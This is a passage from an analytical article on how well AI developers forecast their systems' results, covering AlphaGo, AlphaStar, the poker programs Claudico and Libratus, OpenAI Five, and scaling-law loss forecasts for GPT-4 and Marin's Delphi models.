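AlphaGo won the match 4–1, losing only the fourth game (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*).

### What the ratings implied

In slides presented after the match, DeepMind rated the Seoul version of AlphaGo at about 4,500. In 2017, Silver and colleagues published a rating of 3,739 for the same version. The table converts each estimate of AlphaGo's strength into its chance of winning a single game and then the match. It assumes that Lee's strength on the same scale was about 3,600 and that the games are independent.

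| Basis | AlphaGo's chance per game | Chance of winning the match | Chance of a 4–1 win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, lower figure | 5% | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| October 2015 rating (3,144) | 7% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| Professionals, upper figure | 10% | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| Equal strength | 50% | 50% | 16% |
| Rating published in 2017 (3,739) | 69% | 82% | 35% |
| Rating on the slides (about 4,500) | 99.4% | over 99.99% | 3% |

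The professionals' estimate of 5 to 10% includes the 7% implied by AlphaGo's October rating, so they seem to have judged the program they saw accurately. They were wrong to assume that it would be much the same in March, an assumption Yoo had declined to make.

Lee's single win is strong evidence against the 4,500 rating, because a 4–1 score is about thirteen times as likely if AlphaGo's rating was 3,739. Lowering Lee's assumed rating to 3,500 would raise AlphaGo's chances per game to 80% at the 3,739 rating and 99.7% at the 4,500 rating, making the 4,500 rating even less plausible. AlphaGo's improvement in the five months after the October version was roughly 1,350 points according to the slides, but only 595 according to the 2017 figure.

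However, DeepMind included the match result when it calculated the 2017 rating, so the rating is not an independent check on the match, and it is no surprise that it makes 4–1 look plausible. The tournament used for the rating also allowed only five seconds a move, whereas each player in Seoul had two hours plus extra time. The different time limits, rather than self-play bias, could explain some of the 761-point gap between the two ratings.

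### Whether 50–50 was too cautious

The 4,500 rating implied that AlphaGo was almost certain to win. To get from that rating to 50–50, the team would have had to subtract about 900 points for the possibility that games between programs had inflated it. DeepMind later corrected the rating by 761 points, which would have given AlphaGo about an 82% chance of winning. So 50–50 was probably somewhat low, but in rating points it was much closer than the forecast implied by the 4,500 rating. The slides with the 4,500 figure date from after the match, so they don't prove that the team had it beforehand, but the team did have similar test results.

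Chris Maddison, a University of Toronto doctoral student who worked on AlphaGo, said in an interview after the match that internal tests had given the team confidence, but that nobody knew the program's current strength "calibrated against a human player" as good as Lee. The team knew from the games against Fan Hui how strong AlphaGo had been in October. After that it had only results against other programs, and Maddison said it was hard to know whether such measures were accurate until a person played the program. He spoke with hindsight, but he had little reason to exaggerate the team's earlier doubts, and his account agrees with what Hassabis said on the eve of the match.

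A developer could give AlphaGo about a 50% chance of winning the match for two different reasons. She might think the players are about equal. Or she might think there is an even chance that the rating is right, in which case AlphaGo wins nearly every game, and an even chance that five months of training have achieved nothing against humans, in which case it loses nearly every game. Under the second belief, she should expect a rout in one direction or the other and give a 4–1 win only about a 1% chance. DeepMind published no expected score, so outsiders can't tell which of these it had in mind.

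In a 2020 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, David Silver recalled that just before the match everyone on the team held up fingers to show how many games they expected AlphaGo to win, and that there was "an amazing spread". Silver said he predicted 4–1 because tests had shown that in about one game in five AlphaGo developed what the team called a delusion, a misunderstanding of the position that lasted for tens of moves. AlphaGo seemed far stronger than any human except when it had a delusion, which made it far weaker.

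Silver recalled this four years later, and it matches the result exactly, so it doesn't count as a forecast. He estimated how often the program failed and assumed that Lee would win those games, without using a rating. An 80% chance of winning each game gives a 94% chance of winning the match, far above the company's public figure of 50%. If Silver did hold this view in March 2016, the public figure was either an average of differing opinions or a number for the press, since a company promoting a match has reason to call it even. A written list of the finger votes would have been a better record of what the developers expected than anything they said in public.

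Silver also said that, after seeing a delusion in the fourth game, the team became convinced during the fifth that AlphaGo was misjudging the position again. AlphaGo's estimate had it winning throughout, and it won. In the fourth game, its estimate had been favourable until Lee's 78th move, then collapsed, and it lost. Once a program plays better than the people who built it, they can't reliably tell during a game whether its estimate is right.

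Silver also remembered thinking there was about a 50–50 chance that AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without any human games, could match the earlier programs. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. He added that he saw little value in running an experiment if he was already 95% confident of success. A researcher who chooses projects this way will make many 50–50 forecasts, and a few pleasant surprises among them don't show that he is underconfident.

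Outsiders quickly changed their predictions once play began. After AlphaGo won the first two games, 73 forecasters answered the Metaculus question *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* and collectively gave Lee a 25% chance. That is equivalent to giving AlphaGo a 91% chance of winning each game. Based on the 2017 rating, Lee's chance was about 67%.

### AlphaStar's private wins and public defeat

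DeepMind next attempted StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build bases and direct armies in real time, without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. The company's announcement, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), compares the game to rock-paper-scissors because no single strategy is best. This makes the circular form of rating inflation a serious danger. DeepMind trained its program, AlphaStar, in a "league" of many competing versions, called agents. New agents branched off from existing ones, which stayed in the league as opponents. Some agents trained to beat one particular rival and others to beat the whole population. An agent that could no longer beat an old strategy would therefore lose games and fall in the rankings, but a weakness shared by the whole league could still leave the rankings unaffected.

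On 12 December 2018 AlphaStar beat the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0. TLO played as Protoss, one of the game's three races, although he specialised in another. After another week of training, AlphaStar also beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the world's best Protoss players, 5–0. DeepMind kept both results secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019.

No forecast by the team for these matches seems to be on record. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) lists two public remarks by Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, but neither predicts a result. In March 2018 Vinyals said he didn't know whether the program would be able to beat the best human players. When asked on 3 November whether people could play against it that day, he answered that "it's still a bit early in the research". Less than six weeks later, AlphaStar won its first match against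 a professional.

The ten wins are good evidence that AlphaStar was strong under the conditions of those matches. But they are weak evidence that its developers judged its strength well, because DeepMind could have kept a defeat secret too.

DeepMind did take a risk in the January broadcast, which included a live game. The agents that won in December received information about every visible unit on the map at once, whereas a person sees only the part of the map the camera shows. For the live game, DeepMind used a new agent that had to move the camera like a human player. DeepMind trained this agent and another new one, which used the old interface, against the league. The camera agent was "almost as strong" as the other and passed 7,000 on the internal leaderboard in match-making rating (MMR), StarCraft's counterpart to Elo, but it lost the live game to MaNa.

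One game is little evidence about strength. A player with a true win rate of 74% has about a one in twenty chance of winning ten games in a row, and would still lose about one in four games after that. How AlphaStar lost is more informative. Korzekwa reports that MaNa found and exploited "a blatant failure of the AI to manage its units sensibly". *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* reports that even during the earlier wins, experienced players had noticed decisions that looked poor by professional standards, such as assigning too many workers to the same minerals.

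Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss: the agent coped badly with the camera, it had trained for only seven days, about half as long as the December agents that beat MaNa, or AlphaStar had always had exploitable flaws that MaNa needed several games to find. He thinks the first two matter most, because the new agent seemed less able to handle events on opposite sides of the map. But the agent earned its rating while using the camera and after the same seven days of training, so either handicap, if serious, should have lowered the rating. A rating above 7,000 suggests that the other agents in the league did not exploit the handicap as MaNa did, which is again a problem of shared weaknesses.

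DeepMind may still have been right that the two interfaces were almost equal against the league, just as AlphaGo Zero's rating correctly predicted its games against AlphaGo Master. But forecasting the live game from that comparison also required assuming that MaNa would test the agents in the same way the league did.

### The public ladder and an outsider's forecasts

DeepMind then found a better way to measure AlphaStar. In July 2019, it and Blizzard, the game's publisher, announced that AlphaStar would play on the European ladder, which ranks ordinary competitors. Most of its opponents would not know they were facing a program. The resulting rating came from games against people, so it needed no anchor. But it was biased in another way, because players who didn't know they were facing AlphaStar could not prepare for its habits as MaNa could.

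DeepMind also made the conditions stricter by requiring AlphaStar to use the camera in every game and lowering the limits on how fast it could act. Speed had been an advantage. Korzekwa found that in its games against MaNa, AlphaStar exceeded 400 actions a minute in 14 five-second stretches of combat, while professionals typically peaked at 200 to 350. A forecast based on the December wins was therefore about a somewhat different system.

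By October AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the ladder's top league, with all three races (*AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races*). It won some games against professionals and lost others. This was remarkable less than a year after its first match against a professional, but AlphaStar was not as dominant as its ten straight wins had suggested.

Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who followed the project from outside, predicted in February 2019 that within a year AlphaStar would be able to beat any professional in a best-of-five series, with any races and on any maps, provided that DeepMind added no restriction except the camera. DeepMind added others, so the forecast lapsed. For the case with limits on speed, he had given a chance of "at least over 50%". *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* (Irpan, 2019), written in November with three months left, lowered this to about 45%,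 from an original figure that he said might have been 55%.

His third forecast failed outright. When DeepMind announced the ladder games in July, Irpan wrote that he expected AlphaStar "to beat everyone in blind games by this point". He later blamed what he called announcement bias. DeepMind usually announced things only when it was very confident of the result, so he had taken the announcement as a sign that AlphaStar was already unbeatable. He came to think that DeepMind had disclosed the test partly for legal reasons and was confident only that the test was worth running.

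Like Irpan, most of the friends and colleagues Korzekwa surveyed in early 2019 expected rapid progress. They thought that within two years a program would beat the best players without any of the existing caveats. Korzekwa warned that he had not worded the forecasting questions carefully enough to support firm conclusions.

In July, Irpan made almost the same inference as a Good Judgment Open user had three years earlier, when the user argued from the early match date that AlphaGo must be stronger than the experts believed. The user was right and Irpan was wrong, perhaps because DeepMind was risking more in 2016, when it had arranged to play a famous champion on live television and a heavy defeat would have embarrassed it. Anonymous ladder games carried much less risk, so DeepMind could reasonably start them without knowing how they would go.

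## Poker and Dota 2: trial matches and staff estimates

Developers can also forecast a match by first testing the program against weaker or similar opponents of known strength. They move to stronger opponents until the program stops winning easily. Staff then estimate how much stronger the final opponent is than the best one the program has beaten, and how much the program will improve before the match. No formula gives these two estimates, so the forecast is usually someone's opinion.

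Before two poker matches, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had evidence about how well their programs would play, mostly from games against other programs. OpenAI had similar evidence before three Dota 2 events, from games against human teams.

### Luck in a long poker match

Both poker programs played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which each player holds two private cards and shares five face-up cards with the opponent. There are four rounds of betting, and players can bet as many of their chips as they like. In the second match, each player started every hand with $20,000 in play-money chips, and the big blind, a compulsory opening bet, was $100. A player can therefore lose 200 big blinds in one hand, and the better player can easily be behind after thousands of hands.

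To judge whether a win is more than luck, researchers compare the average winnings per hand with their standard error, the typical size of the error that luck produces in that average:

standard error = s/√n.

Here n is the number of hands and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much results vary from hand to hand. If two sides are equally good, the average will be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero only 5% of the time, and researchers conventionally call such a result statistically significant. Brown and Sandholm (2017) report that their program Libratus won by an average of about $14.70 a hand over 120,000 hands, and that the probability of such a margin arising by luck was 0.0002. Given those figures, s is about $1,400.

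| Hands played | Standard error per hand | Smallest significant margin per hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $44 | $87 |
| 20,000 | $9.90 | $19.40 |
| 80,000 | $4.95 | $9.70 |
| 120,000 | $4.04 | $7.90 |
| 1,000,000 | $1.40 | $2.70 |

*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports that professionals consider a margin of $9 a hand huge at these stakes. Yet a professional who won by that much over 20,000 hands could not rule out luck.

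Organisers of both matches used duplicate scoring to reduce the effect of luck. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes the method. Two humans play the same hands against the program with the cards reversed, so each human gets the cards that the program gets against the other. In the Libratus match, if the players had bet all their chips before the last card, the organisers also split the pot according to each side's chance of winning. A player with an 80% chance of winning a $40,000 pot received $32,000 instead of all or nothing.

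Burch and colleagues extended this idea to the whole hand. Their method, AIVAT, estimates how much each card and each of the program's own random choices helped or hurt it, then corrects the result. The corrections average zero, so they favour neither side, and the method needs less than a tenth as many hands to reach the same precision. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports a larger reduction in games against a program, with 5,000 hands giving the precision of about 150,000. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) points out that the reduction is smaller when the tester knows fewer of the players' strategies. This limits the method in matches against people, because nobody can write down a human's strategy in full.

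### Claudico's "statistical tie"

Tuomas Sandholm, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, built the poker program Claudico with his doctoral students Noam Brown and Sam Ganzfried. In April and May 2015 it played four of the world's top ten specialists at a Pittsburgh casino. *Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence* (Walters and Watts, 2015) quoted Sandholm's forecast on the opening day: "I think it's a 50-50 proposition." He added that there was "a good chance we'll lose this thing".

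There was little evidence from trial matches. Claudico and its immediate predecessor had beaten the best programs and one fairly good professional, but no elite player, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015). Sandholm warned that winning a competition among programs did not make Claudico the equal of human players. His 50% estimate therefore seems to have reflected ignorance more than a belief that the two sides were evenly matched. After the match, he said the team had had "no idea" how Claudico would do against elite players.

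Doug Polk, widely considered the world's best player of this form of poker, thought the humans had an edge but said he did not know what he would be facing. Halfway through the match, Carnegie Mellon University said all four professionals had been confident they would crush Claudico. That statement is weaker evidence than Polk's own words because the university published it when the humans were already ahead.

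The humans won by $732,713 in chips over 80,000 hands, or $9.16 a hand. The university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called this a "statistical tie", and Sandholm called the tie "a tremendous achievement".

The humans' lead of $9.16 a hand fell just short of the $9.70 that the table gives for significance. Two equal sides would finish at least this far apart about 6% of the time. But calling the result a "tie" is misleading, because failing to rule out equality is not evidence that the sides were equally good. The result is more than five times as likely if the humans' true advantage was $9.16 a hand as it is if they had none, and it is as likely with an advantage of $18 a hand as with none. At the same rate of winning, about 10,000 more hands would have made the lead significant. AIVAT would probably have settled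 the question with the hands already played, by cutting the standard error to about $1.60.

Polk rejected the description too, writing that he would "say the humans have the edge", according to The Robot Report. The same article gives the humans' lead as less than half of 1% of the $170 million that the players bet. That small percentage is weak evidence of who played better, because the total depends on how large the players' bets were.

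Sandholm's forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.25. Spice and Watts also reported that Sandholm was confident AI would soon clearly outplay top professionals. Jason Les, one of the four players, called the progress since Claudico's predecessor "huge", and according to the announcement, this suggested that AI might need only another year. The rematch took place 20 months later, with no comparable match in between, so nobody can tell whether a program could have won sooner.

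### Libratus and the betting odds

Libratus played four professionals for 20 days in January 2017. *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* (Spice, 2017) reported on the opening day that betting sites were offering odds between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1 against the program. Those odds imply a 17 to 20% chance of winning, or slightly less after allowing for the bookmakers' profit. Les, who was playing again, said he didn't know what to expect. He compared Libratus to someone who had practised in Antarctica for years and never played anyone else.

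Sandholm's estimate seems to have been recorded only after the match. In *Tuomas Sandholm*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalled thinking "we had about a 50 50 shot". He knew Libratus was much stronger than Claudico, but found it hard to say before trying how it would do against top humans. His recollection doesn't count as a forecast, though hindsight would more likely have raised his figure than lowered it.

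The team's test results make 50% look reasonable. Brown and Sandholm report that Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8, their 2016 champion program, by $6.30 a hand, give or take $2.80. Claudico had lost to the humans by $9.16 a hand. Assuming such margins can be added, Libratus would be level with the humans if Baby Tartanian8 was $2.86 a hand better than Claudico. That is plausible, because Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs in the 2016 championship by $1.20 and $2.40 a hand. Brown and Sandholm don't date their tests, so the team may not have had all these results before the match.

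Libratus won by $1,766,250, or $14.72 a hand, and beat each of the four players individually. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* called the win statistically significant, and this time the margin was nearly twice what the test required. The penalties for the bettors' forecasts are 0.64 to 0.69, compared with 0.25 for Sandholm's recalled estimate.

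Luck in the two human matches could explain part of the difference between breaking even and $14.72. The opponents had also changed. Bjorn Li and Polk, who had won a combined $742,704 from Claudico, did not play in 2017. Les and Dong Kim, who played in both matches, had lost a combined $9,991 to Claudico. These totals depend heavily on luck, but they give some reason to think the second team was weaker.

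A third reason is that games against programs don't reward everything that helps against people. Brown and Sandholm found that a simplified Libratus went from losing $0.80 a hand against Baby Tartanian8 to winning $1.80 when it dropped moves that it rarely chose, although chance could explain both figures. But dropping those moves also made the program more predictable and so easier for a human to exploit. A team that chose its program by trial results alone might therefore have sent a weaker one to the casino. The full Libratus kept those moves in the last two betting rounds and worked out a fresh strategy for each hand as it played. In a small version of poker, that technique reduced the most that an ideal opponent could win by more than 90%. Games against an opponent that doesn't look for weaknesses won't show much of this benefit. Games between programs therefore probably understated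 Libratus's strength against people, although they had exaggerated AlphaGo's.

Libratus also changed during the match. Each night it identified the three gaps in its strategy that seemed most important, based on the humans' bets that day, and computed responses to them. The humans adapted too, studying the day's hands together every evening, with outside help if they wanted it. The p-value of 0.0002 depends on treating every hand as independent, which Brown and Sandholm acknowledge is a simplification.

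Forecasting was no easier during the match. Sandholm recalled that betting sites still gave Libratus only even odds after it had won on each of the first three days. By the end of the sixth day the humans were within $50,000, and Les later said that they were "feeling really confident", according to *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017). At 6,000 hands a day, luck alone typically moves the total by about $270,000 over six days, so the score gave neither side good reason for confidence. The next day the humans tried re-raising on every hand, but the plan failed and they never caught up.

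### OpenAI Five's trial opponents

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI first built a bot for one-on-one games. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) reported that in the week before its public match in August 2017, the bot was undefeated in private games against many professionals, including the world's top one-on-one player. The bot then won the public match. When the trial opponents are as strong as the final one, staff barely have to adjust the trial results to predict the final match.

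The gap was much wider for OpenAI Five, which controlled a whole team of heroes. In June 2018, OpenAI (2018) published the system's results against five human teams. The percentiles show where those teams' players rank among all Dota 2 players.

| Trial opponent | Skill percentile | Result for OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | 46th | One win and one loss in mid-May, then won every game with the 6 June version |
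| Strong players from the audience, new to playing together | 90th–99th | Won every game |
| Staff of Valve, the game's publisher | 46th–90th | Won every game |
| Amateur team | 93rd | Won two of the first three games |
| Semi-professional team | 99th | Won two of the first three games |

OpenAI said it had expected "to lose soundly" to the last two teams. It published this only after those games, but the admission is unflattering and came within weeks, so it is decent evidence that staff had underrated the program. The company aimed to beat top professionals that August at The International, the game's annual championship. It thought it had "a real shot", which is too vague to score, and said it didn't know whether the goal was achievable.

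### A win and two losses in August 2018

On 5 August OpenAI Five played a best-of-three match in San Francisco against five players from the top 0.05%, four of whom had been professionals. Before the match, OpenAI engineer Filip Wolski said that the team was "feeling strong" but that "it could go either way". One of the human players, known as Fogged, put his team's chances at 20%, according to PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* (2018).

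OpenAI Five won the first two games easily. It lost the third, in which the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it. If Wolski meant 50%, his penalty is 0.25. Fogged's figure implies an 80% chance that the program would win, for a penalty of 0.04, so the opponent forecast better than the developer. But Fogged was half joking, and one match is too little to rank them.

OpenAI's further trial matches over the next two weeks went badly. On 21 August, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman tweeted that Team Secret, the fourth-ranked professional team, had "crushed" OpenAI Five on 9 August, though the program won the first game. It had also lost to several non-professional teams in the week before his tweet. The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* reproduced the tweet. Developers rarely disclose private defeats just before a public match, and Brockman's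 disclosure allowed outsiders to correct their forecasts.

Before the first game at The International on 22 August, Brockman told a reporter that a poll of employees had put the chance of winning below 50 percent, which he called "the general consensus" (The Verge, *Humans grab victory in first of three Dota 2 matches against OpenAI*, 2018). OpenAI Five lost that game to paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams, and lost the next day to a team of Chinese star players.

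The poll favored the correct outcome, but its exact score is unknown. For a loss, an average estimate of 49% would receive a penalty of 0.24, and one of 20% would receive 0.04. Brockman also didn't say how many people voted, how much they disagreed, or whether they were forecasting the first game or the whole event. Still, he announced the poll's result in advance, whereas DeepMind's finger vote before the Lee Sedol match became public only years later.

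Some of the players who had lost in San Francisco were further off than the staff. After that match, PC Gamer asked them how the program would do at The International. Fogged answered, "The bots will win." MoonMeander expected the professionals to lose a few games before working out how to bring the odds closer to even. The players had seen one impressive performance, while the staff had since seen the program lose to weaker teams than it would face in Vancouver.

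The conditions had changed as well. In San Francisco, each hero had its own indestructible courier, a unit that delivers items, and the constant supplies let the program attack without pause. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that the team replaced these with a single vulnerable courier and began training under the new rule only six days before publishing the results. The team expected the change to weaken the program for a while, but did not blame it for the losses. A third party also supplied the line-ups of heroes, which OpenAI Five had picked itself in its two wins. Fogged's forecast was therefore partly about a different contest, and the employees had better reason to know that the conditions had changed.

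### The 2019 match against the champions

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five played OG, the team that had won The International the previous summer. Introducing the match in *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*, Brockman said OG was "simply on another level" compared with the program's earlier opponents, so "we don't know what's going to happen". OpenAI Five won 2–0.

Brockman's statement is compatible with a 20% or a 90% chance of winning, and a host has good reason to keep an audience in suspense. Evidence that OpenAI released afterwards suggests the program's chances were better than even. Irpan (2019), the researcher who had followed AlphaStar, noted that the program had privately beaten three professional teams 2–0 each. A program that wins 61% of its games has about a one in twenty chance of winning six in a row. However, OpenAI announced these series only alongside the victory over OG and, like DeepMind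 with AlphaStar, could have left out any defeats. Irpan also pointed out that a ranking based on tournament results then placed OG about eleventh in the world, so the champions may not have been as far above the trial opponents as Brockman suggested.

The team had also tested the new version against the one that played at The International. The new version, trained with eight times as much computation, won 99.9% of games (OpenAI, 2019), which is a lead of 1,200 points by the Elo formula. If the older version was 200 points weaker than OG, and only half of the improvement carried over to games against people, the new version would still be 400 points stronger than OG. It would have a 91% chance of winning each game and a 98% chance of winning a best-of-three match. The 99.9% somewhat overstates the improvement, because both versions played on the current edition of the game and the older one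 had trained on an earlier edition. As with AlphaGo, a forecaster had to judge how much of a rating gain against programs would carry over to games against people, and Brockman gave no figure.

### Brockman's rule about overtaking opponents

When Brockman disclosed the staff poll, he also gave a different kind of forecast. He said OpenAI usually started playing teams when the program was "about at their level", and "a week or two later we surpass them". This had happened several times. The rule depends on self-play improving the program at a steady rate and on the next human opponent never being far ahead. Under those conditions, a program that wins about half its games against a team today should be clearly ahead after two more weeks of training.

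The early trials loosely fit Brockman's rule. OpenAI Five was evenly matched with the staff team in mid-May, and the 6 June version, three weeks later, beat that team every time. But Brockman presumably based his rule on results like these, so they aren't an independent test of it.

Team Secret is a better test of Brockman's rule. The program won one game against that team on 9 August, then lost 13 days later to paiN, a lower-ranked team. The rule failed if one win out of three means the program was about at Team Secret's level, but it didn't apply yet if "crushed" means the program was still well below. Brockman never said how close the program had to be, so his rule is hard to refute.

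Both games at The International were close, and OpenAI said that its program had kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each. The rule implied, then, that the program would overtake teams of that standard by early September. Its next public match against professionals came almost eight months after those games. By then it had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2, up from 10,000. The victory over OG shows that Brockman was right about the direction of progress, but it doesn't show that one or two weeks would have been enough.

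The first half of his rule helps explain why developers so often give even odds. If a team seeks out opponents about as strong as its program, 50% will often be a sensible forecast. Sandholm gave that figure for both poker matches, once in advance and once from memory, and Wolski's "either way" suggests something similar. Their programs won two of those three matches. But always forecasting 50% doesn't help anyone predict which matches a program will win. The employee poll was more useful because it fell below 50% before the losses.

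### The program's own estimates

OpenAI Five's estimates of its own chance of winning can be scored like developer forecasts, although the program produced them itself. In late June 2018 the team added an output to the neural network that estimated the probability of winning from the current state of the game. Staff then realised they could apply it to the first moment of a game to compare line-ups of heroes, and ran it on 11 million possible pairings. The program used these estimates to choose its heroes in the first two games in San Francisco. OpenAI (2018) published the estimate for each game after both sides had their heroes.

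| Game on 5 August 2018 | Estimated chance of winning | Result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | Won | 0.0025 |
| Second | 76.2% | Won | 0.0566 |
| Third, with heroes chosen by the audience | 2.9% | Lost | 0.0008 |
| Average | | | 0.020 |

All three estimates put the eventual winner's chance above 50%, and their Brier score of 0.020 is excellent. The first estimate was also informative, because human observers had thought the line-ups were about even.

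But the score partly reflects luck. Even if the three probabilities were exactly right, the chance of at least one upset would have been 30%, and the program's expected Brier score would have been 0.086. The results also barely distinguish these estimates from more cautious ones. If the true chances of winning were 80%, 65% and 15%, the same three results would have had a probability of 44%, compared with 70% under the program's figures, a ratio of only 1.6 to one in favour of the program's figures.

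OpenAI Five had also learned only from games against itself and its past versions, so its 95% estimate probably described the advantage its heroes would have if both sides played as it did, rather than its chance of beating these five people. That figure would be too low against weaker players and too high against stronger ones. At The International, the program's estimated chances were again good well into both games, but it lost both.

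## Language models: extrapolating from smaller training runs

Developers of language models forecast much as the Deep Blue team did in 1990. They measure how small systems improve with computing power and extend the trend to a system that nobody has built. They fit the trend to their own series of experiments, whereas the chess team borrowed a figure from an older machine. Developers also use forecasts to catch problems early, because a large training run costs too much to repeat. A result far from the forecast suggests that the run may be going wrong.

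Developers are best at forecasting a model's loss, which measures its error at predicting text. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a passage. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. The loss would be 1.39 if the model always assigned the correct token a probability of 25%, and 0.69 if it always assigned 50%.

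### Fitting the curve

A laboratory begins by training a series of small models with the same design and the same kind of data. For each model it records the computing power C that training used and the final loss L on text kept out of the training data. It then finds the values of a, b and c that bring the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

closest to the recorded points. A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, because text is never fully predictable. Finally, the laboratory puts the planned run's computing power into the formula and reads off the loss.

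The small models have to perform well for the computing power used to train them. A laboratory can use the same computing power to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot, and a bad choice raises the loss. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta chose the size of its flagship Llama 3 model. Meta trained several sizes of model at each level of computing power, fitted a parabola to their losses and took the lowest point as the best size for that level. Extending the trend in these best sizes gave a flagship model with 402 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and Meta built one with 405 billion.

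In an invented example, a laboratory trains four small models, using 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of computing power, and plans a run of 10 million units. The formula with a = 2, b = −0.1 and c = 1 fits the four losses. Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the part of the loss above the floor, c, by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79. At 10 million units that part is 2 × 10^(−0.7) = 0.40, so the forecast loss is 1 + 0.40 = 1.40. The table compares this formula with two others, one with a floor of 0.8 (a = 2.19, b = −0.087) and one with a floor of 1.2 (a = 1.81, b = −0.117).

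| Computing power | Measured loss | Formula with floor 0.8 | Formula with floor 1.0 | Formula with floor 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 3.01 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.59 | 2.59 | 2.58 |
| 100 | 2.26 | 2.27 | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| 10,000 | | 1.78 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| 10,000,000 (planned run) | | 1.34 | 1.40 | 1.47 |

All three formulas come within 0.01 of every measurement, so the small runs give little basis for choosing between them. At ten times the largest small run, their forecasts differ by only 0.04. At the planned run they differ by 0.13. That gap matters because, under the middle formula, a model could reach a loss of 1.47 with less than a fifth of the computing power it needs to reach 1.40.

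Different versions of the formula can fit the small runs about equally well but predict different losses for the large one. A laboratory that publishes only its best fit hides this uncertainty. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) presents an algorithm that searches all the versions that fit about equally well for the highest predicted loss. This bound still assumes that the formula has the right shape and that the large run will go as smoothly as the small ones.

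### GPT-4's recorded forecasts

The best-known forecasts of this kind appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the formula above to models it had trained by the same methods as GPT-4, each with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, so the extrapolation was as long as the one in the invented example. Shortly after the GPT-4 run started, and without using any partial results, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on its internal code, which was not in the training data. The company reported that the forecast had "high accuracy" and published a chart, but did not give a figure for the error in the text.

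OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would write programs. It used HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short functions in the programming language Python, and fitted models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The formula was

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k),

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are positive constants. The right-hand side has no floor, so the formula implies that with enough computing power a model would solve every problem on every attempt.

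The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a problem that a small model never solves can't be included in the fit. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on the smaller models' results. It registered the forecasts before GPT-4's training ended, using only information available before training began. OpenAI charted the results for the third-easiest group, called that forecast very accurate, and wrote that the other five were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

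Leaving out the hardest problems is a significant gap, even if there are few of them, because a forecast is most useful for problems that no small model can solve. Developers want to know whether a large model will suddenly be able to solve those. If small models already solve a problem sometimes, larger ones will probably solve it more often, and the only question is how much more.

An average of the logarithms of pass rates also can't be converted into an average pass rate. Suppose a model solves one problem on 90% of attempts and another on 10%. Its average pass rate is 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval as a whole, but nobody can work out from the published forecasts what score OpenAI had expected.

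The report also describes a trend that reversed. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition, had collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. One of them, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge a gamble by its odds even when the outcome suggests the opposite judgment. Earlier models had become worse at the task as they grew, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did much better. OpenAI cited the task as evidence that some abilities were still hard to predict.

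OpenAI published no forecasts for the results that attracted the most attention, such as GPT-4's score in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. OpenAI also withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used, so outsiders can't repeat the fit. And because OpenAI released the forecasts together with the results, readers have to trust the company about when it made them and whether it made others that failed.

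OpenAI wrote that it planned to register forecasts "across various capabilities before large model training begins", and hoped that other developers would do the same. Few seem to have done so publicly.

### Forecasts of loss that outsiders can check

The clearest exception is Marin, a project that develops language models in the open. In 2026 it released a series of models called Delphi, along with the scaling law it had fitted to the smaller ones. According to the page for one of these models, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the team registered a forecast of its largest run's final loss in advance, and the forecast was within 0.2% of the result. The largest run used 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps that developers count to measure computation, and the forecast required about a three-hundredth as many.

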